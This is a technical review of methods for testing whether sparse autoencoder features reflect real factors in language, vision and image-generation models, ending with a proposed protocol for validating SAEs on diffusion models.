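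No published work seems to measure whether an SAE's features tile a continuous variable in a generator's activations. One could test this by generating the same object in several dozen hues and plotting each feature's value against hue. A feature that acts as a tile would fire on a narrow arc of the hue circle, while a feature that represents one side of a coordinate would fire on about half of it.

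### What tiles are still good for

A tile is useful even if the network has no separate variable for it. For example, a user can find orange patches with a feature that fires on them. Colour words divide the ring in much the same way, so people may well find 32 named tiles easier to use than two coordinates. Tiles may also be enough for a user who wants to paint a region orange.

These features are less suitable for moving a variable by a controlled amount. If red is at 0° on the circle and blue is at 240°, adding the blue direction once to a red activation gives magenta, at 300°. Adding it ten times gives a hue within about 5° of blue, but the activation is now 9.5 times too long. Subtracting the red direction once and adding the blue direction once gives exactly blue. A user who knows that the two features belong to one ring can therefore make an edit that neither feature can make alone.

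Mazur and colleagues report an example of this kind. With the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", suppressing the features for red mostly produced a green apple, and strengthening the features for blue had no visible effect. Doing both produced a blue apple for three of five starting seeds. They tried this on only one prompt, and the same result could occur if red and blue were separate factors that compete with each other.

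## Testing whether learned features reflect the model

Good reconstruction can't show whether the blue apple came from a hue ring or from two competing colour factors. SAEs can reconstruct activations well even when their training data contain no sparse factors. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as one layer of the image encoder SigLIP. These SAEs left 10.6% of the layer's variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained the same way on real activations. Convincing example images aren't sufficient evidence either, since every hue tile would have some, and so would a feature that merges beaks with feathers.

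A test is useful if features that don't match the model's factors would probably fail it. Researchers can build activations from factors they chose and check whether an SAE finds those factors. On a real model, they can compare trained features with random ones, change one concept in an image and see which features respond, or train a second SAE and check whether it learns the same features.

### Synthetic data with known factors

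Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 factors, each with a random direction. Each activation contained 20 factors on average, with strengths of around 1. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. They then looked for decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a true factor. In a random dictionary of this size, the closest direction to a given factor would typically have a similarity of about 0.35.

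When all factors were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the factors, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. The researchers suggest that fixing the number of active features for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic setting, the rarest factors appeared in about one activation in 300,000 and the most common in one in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the factors and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered factors were common ones. Recovering those is enough for a good explained-variance score, because the most common 8% of factors account for about 55% of the activity in these data.

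This test is probably harder than a real network would be. The compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed, $2k\ln(n/k)$, is about 203 here, twice as many as are available. Even with the correct directions, cross-talk would often give some absent factor a reading of about 1.6, higher than most factors that are present. Factors that a network cannot read are of little use to it, so it would probably not pack them this tightly. For the SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained on image generators, the same estimate was 725 dimensions, fewer than the 1,152 available.

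The test is also too easy because its factors are independent of one another. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated it on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated factors. TopK with $k = 20$ explained 89.7% of the variance, and its closest directions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true ones. BatchTopK with $k = 100$ explained almost as much, 89.1%, but its average similarity was only 0.49. These results favour TopK, the design that most studies of image generators use, but they don't cover factors that are curved or don't add.

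### Dictionaries with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with restricted SAEs that could not learn some of their weights. If a measure of quality reflects what an SAE has learned, the restricted SAEs should score much worse.

Three restrictions keep part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay random throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them. With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each feature, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. With a soft-frozen decoder, training can change the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

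The main experiments applied SAEs to the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time. Interpretability was measured by having GPT-4o-mini describe a feature from its strongest examples, then having a second copy use the description to guess which of 100 text passages activated the feature. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.87, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

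The other two tests come from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts. Causal editing transfers selected feature values from one word to another. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while leaving its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

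| | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the paper's summary, trained SAEs score 0.72 on probing against a baseline's 0.69, and 0.72 on editing against 0.73, but the baseline scores come from two different decoders. The frozen decoder did almost as well as the trained SAEs at probing but much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across three models and layers, with three training runs each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs, although the gaps are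 much smaller than one would hope.

The gaps may be small because the measures are weak. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen baseline explained none of the variance and classified texts no better than chance, yet scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A near-tie in editing scores therefore gives almost no information about the features. Probing is weak for a different reason, which is that among tens of thousands of features, some will separate two groups of texts by luck.

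The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point can turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any factor. In a fully random dictionary of this size, the closest direction would reach about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given factor. Their calculation holds for directions chosen without training, but partial alignment may be enough to score well. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to a factor to about 0.3, but the scores fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64 for probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing.

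The features may also be weak. Korznikov and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models on which, according to its title, even simple baselines outperform SAEs. But AxBench tests usefulness, and a feature can match a real factor and still work poorly as a control, as erasure in image generators shows. The near-ties are better evidence against the measures than against the features. A high score on any of these measures is evidence of learned factors only if a random dictionary cannot achieve the same score.

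### Matching features to human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for measures that do separate trained SAEs from random ones. They used photographs that people had already labelled, with 312 bird attributes in the CUB dataset and 80 kinds of object in COCO. Their SAEs have 128 to 4,096 features and decompose one vector per image from the encoders CLIP and DINOv2.

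For each label, the method looks for up to three features that together fire on most of the labelled images and few others. It scores them with F1, which combines the share of labelled images on which they fire with the share of the images they fire on that have the label. Suppose 100 images show birds with striped bellies. One feature fires on 40 of them and on no other images. Another fires on 50 of the remaining 60 and on 10 images of birds without striped bellies. Separately, the features score 0.57 and 0.63. Counting an image when either feature fires raises the score to 0.90. Allowing several features per label avoids penalising an SAE for splitting a concept across features.

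A feature can match a label for the wrong reason. One feature that matched "sports ball" had four tennis pictures as its strongest examples, including one with no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, with a changed colour or pattern for example, and 2,534 scenes with one kind of object removed. Their score, TAPAScore, is

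$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether any of the matched features fires. If "spotted" features switch on in 60% of pairs that gain spots and "solid" features switch off in 50% of the same pairs, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. For removed objects, only the second term counts.

Replacing the trained SAEs with untrained ones clearly lowered the matching score and reduced TAPAScore almost to zero. Three existing measures failed this check on at least one dataset. On one of them, which compares nearest neighbours before and after encoding, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained one. This is good evidence that SAEs learn something about visual concepts and that a suitable measure can detect it.

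These results are weaker evidence that SAEs find individual factors. Simple classifiers trained on the same vectors matched the labels much better than SAE features did, so individual features and small groups of them lacked much of the information about the labels. Features for attributes that had not changed also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Random switching in both directions cancels out in TAPAScore, so a good score doesn't rule it out.

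As TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors grew, matching to the labels improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Matching can improve by chance when there are more features to choose from. Even an untrained SAE matched the labels better as it grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract its matching score when they compare sizes.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, checked an automatic score against human judgments rather than existing labels. They trained SAEs on image patches from DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer. For each feature, one model captions the 16 cells of a 4×4 grid over each image. A language model then uses the captions to infer a concept and predict the feature's activation in new images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In a survey of 16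 people, human scores correlated moderately with the automatic ones (0.62). The survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

The SAEs explained 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. TopK scored lowest, at 0.02 to 0.16. That result may not apply to typical TopK SAEs, because these had about 20% of their features active at once, compared with 3% in Surkov and colleagues' densest SAEs on SDXL Turbo. A design that selects features one after another, with under 1% active, scored 0.28 to 0.43. Most of the standard measures agreed poorly with each other and with the new score. Shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on the captions, but the researchers report no score for an untrained SAE. Some of the low scores may come from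 captions that leave out what the feature responds to.

### Training again from a different seed

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights. If an SAE finds the model's own factors, another SAE trained on the same activations with a different seed should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

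That is hard to reconcile with TopK's success on synthetic data, because two SAEs that had each recovered 99.9% of the factors would agree almost completely. Real activations therefore can't closely resemble the easiest synthetic setting. Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that TopK had no clear advantage over its frozen versions on Gemma 2.

SAEs trained with different seeds can learn the same subspaces even when their individual features differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with another seed. The stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually, but they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. Hue tiles that differ between two training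 runs would behave this way, since both sets lie in the same plane.

Similar directions are not enough for a match, because two features can add the same vector on different patches. Li therefore tested what happens when one removes each feature from an image encoder. If removing a feature changes the encoder's output by $\delta_1$, and removing its closest match in the other SAE changes it by $\delta_2$, the error is

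$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta_2-\delta_1\|^2}{\sum\|\delta_1\|^2}$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half its size, the pair just passes.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, two on DINOv2 and one on SigLIP, and tested 2,560 feature pairs per setting. Between 12% and 70% passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder or when Li shuffled the matches between trained features, so the test does not pass just any two features. However, the SAEs on one DINOv2 layer averaged 552 active features on 768-dimensional activations, so features can recur even when the code is not sparse.

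The test is expensive because the rest of the encoder has to run after every removal. A cheaper one compares what the two features add at the layer itself. If $c$ is the similarity of their directions, $\rho$ the similarity of their activation patterns and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the error there is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

A pair with identical directions and equal strengths but $\rho = 0.8$ has an error of 0.4, so it fails. This check takes less computation than the full test and mispredicted its result for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first round of images, compared with 3.4% for a rule based on the similarity of the encoder and decoder weights. Li added the check after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors on a second sample of features.

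Seed stability can rule out features that depend on the starting weights, but not errors that occur in every run, so a feature that reappears is not necessarily a factor. For example, a merged beak-and-feathers feature would pass the seed test, because whatever leads one SAE to merge the two would also lead the other to.

### Evidence in favour of learned features

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports more positive results across several kinds of model. One test uses WordNet, which arranges the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a hierarchy, with orcas and grey whales both under "whale". For each feature, the test finds the narrowest category that contains every class on which the feature fires. The feature's coverage is the share of classes in that category on which it fires, so a feature that fires on every kind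 of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1.

Of the 491,520 SAE features across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 (about 0.1%) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random vectors and none of DINOv2's own channels. Training makes such features more common, but they are still rare, and a feature that fires on only one class gets full coverage automatically. At layer 36, 90 features with full coverage fired on more than one class. Their headings included sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

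Olson and colleagues also trained classifiers on SAE features from ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on unusual images. For DINOv2, using SAE features instead of the original vectors raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8% on photographs chosen to be difficult, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic depictions. SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original vectors, so sparsity seems to have helped where accuracy rose. For ResNet, an older image classifier, SAE features lowered accuracy on every dataset.

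In LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, some of the most active features were the same when the model described a picture of an object and when it defined the object's name. The researchers call this result preliminary. Comparing mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a castle and a definition of "ox", would show how much overlap to expect when the picture and word are unrelated.

For image generation, they trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and steered the encoded prompt before it reached the denoising network, so the results concern features of the text, not of the developing image. Adding the feature's label to the prompt raised the prompt's CLIP similarity to the steered image from 0.216 to 0.228. The increase was statistically significant over 100 cases, but adding the label might also have raised the prompt's similarity to the original images, and they did not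 compare the results with steering in random directions. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, was much harder to steer, and many of its features had no clear meaning.

### Which tests cover image generators

Researchers ran the frozen-weight, labelling and seed tests above on language models and image encoders. Some studies of image generators report related results, but from narrower tests.

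| Test | Models | Related result on an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen random weights | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | On two generators, the right feature erased 54% and 44% of a style, and a wrong one 3.5% and 1.2% |
| Labels and edited images | CLIP, DINOv2 | Features predicted object outlines with an average overlap of 0.26 |
| Different seeds | Llama 3 8B, DINOv2, SigLIP | Directions from SDXL Turbo also steered SDXL |

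The wrong style feature in Xu and colleagues' experiment was also a trained feature, so the comparison shows that the choice of feature matters, but not that a random dictionary would have done worse. Tinaz and colleagues didn't compare their outlines with a simple guess. The transfer from SDXL Turbo to SDXL applies one dictionary to two related models, so it doesn't show whether a second SAE would have learned the same directions. Xu and colleagues and Yeung and colleagues each trained every SAE design once.

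Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, but only by looking at example images. Some trained features at two layers were clearer than random ones, while many at the other two layers were ambiguous. These mixed results are a reason not to rely on example images to judge a diffusion SAE either.

### A protocol for a diffusion SAE

A researcher could combine these tests on one layer of an image generator as follows.

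1. **Train the comparisons first.** Train three SAEs from different seeds, one with a frozen random decoder and one on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. In a multi-step model, match the mean and covariance at each denoising step. Keep the dictionary size and $k$ the same. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU, so five of that size would take two and a half days.

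2. **Check the basic numbers.** Report explained variance around each channel's own average, the share of features in use and the highest firing rates, all by denoising step. High reconstruction with few features in use is a reason to fix the centring before going further.

3. **Match features between seeds.** Compare what each pair adds at the same patches and steps, not only their directions. For a sample of pairs, remove each feature during one step and compare the changes in the predicted noise. Finished images are less suitable because small differences can grow over the remaining steps. If features don't match, check whether groups of them span the same subspace.

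4. **Change one thing at a time.** Generate pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differ in one property, and discard pairs in which anything else has changed. Choose features on half of the pairs and test them on the other half, with the frozen and Gaussian SAEs as baselines. Include images that separate properties which usually occur together, such as a beak on an animal without feathers. For a continuous property such as hue, use several dozen levels to see whether each feature covers only a narrow range.

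5. **Steer against simple alternatives.** Choose the strength on separate prompts, then compare the feature with a random direction of the same length and with the difference between average activations. Score the images with a network that played no part in choosing the feature, and have people judge a sample without knowing which method produced each image.
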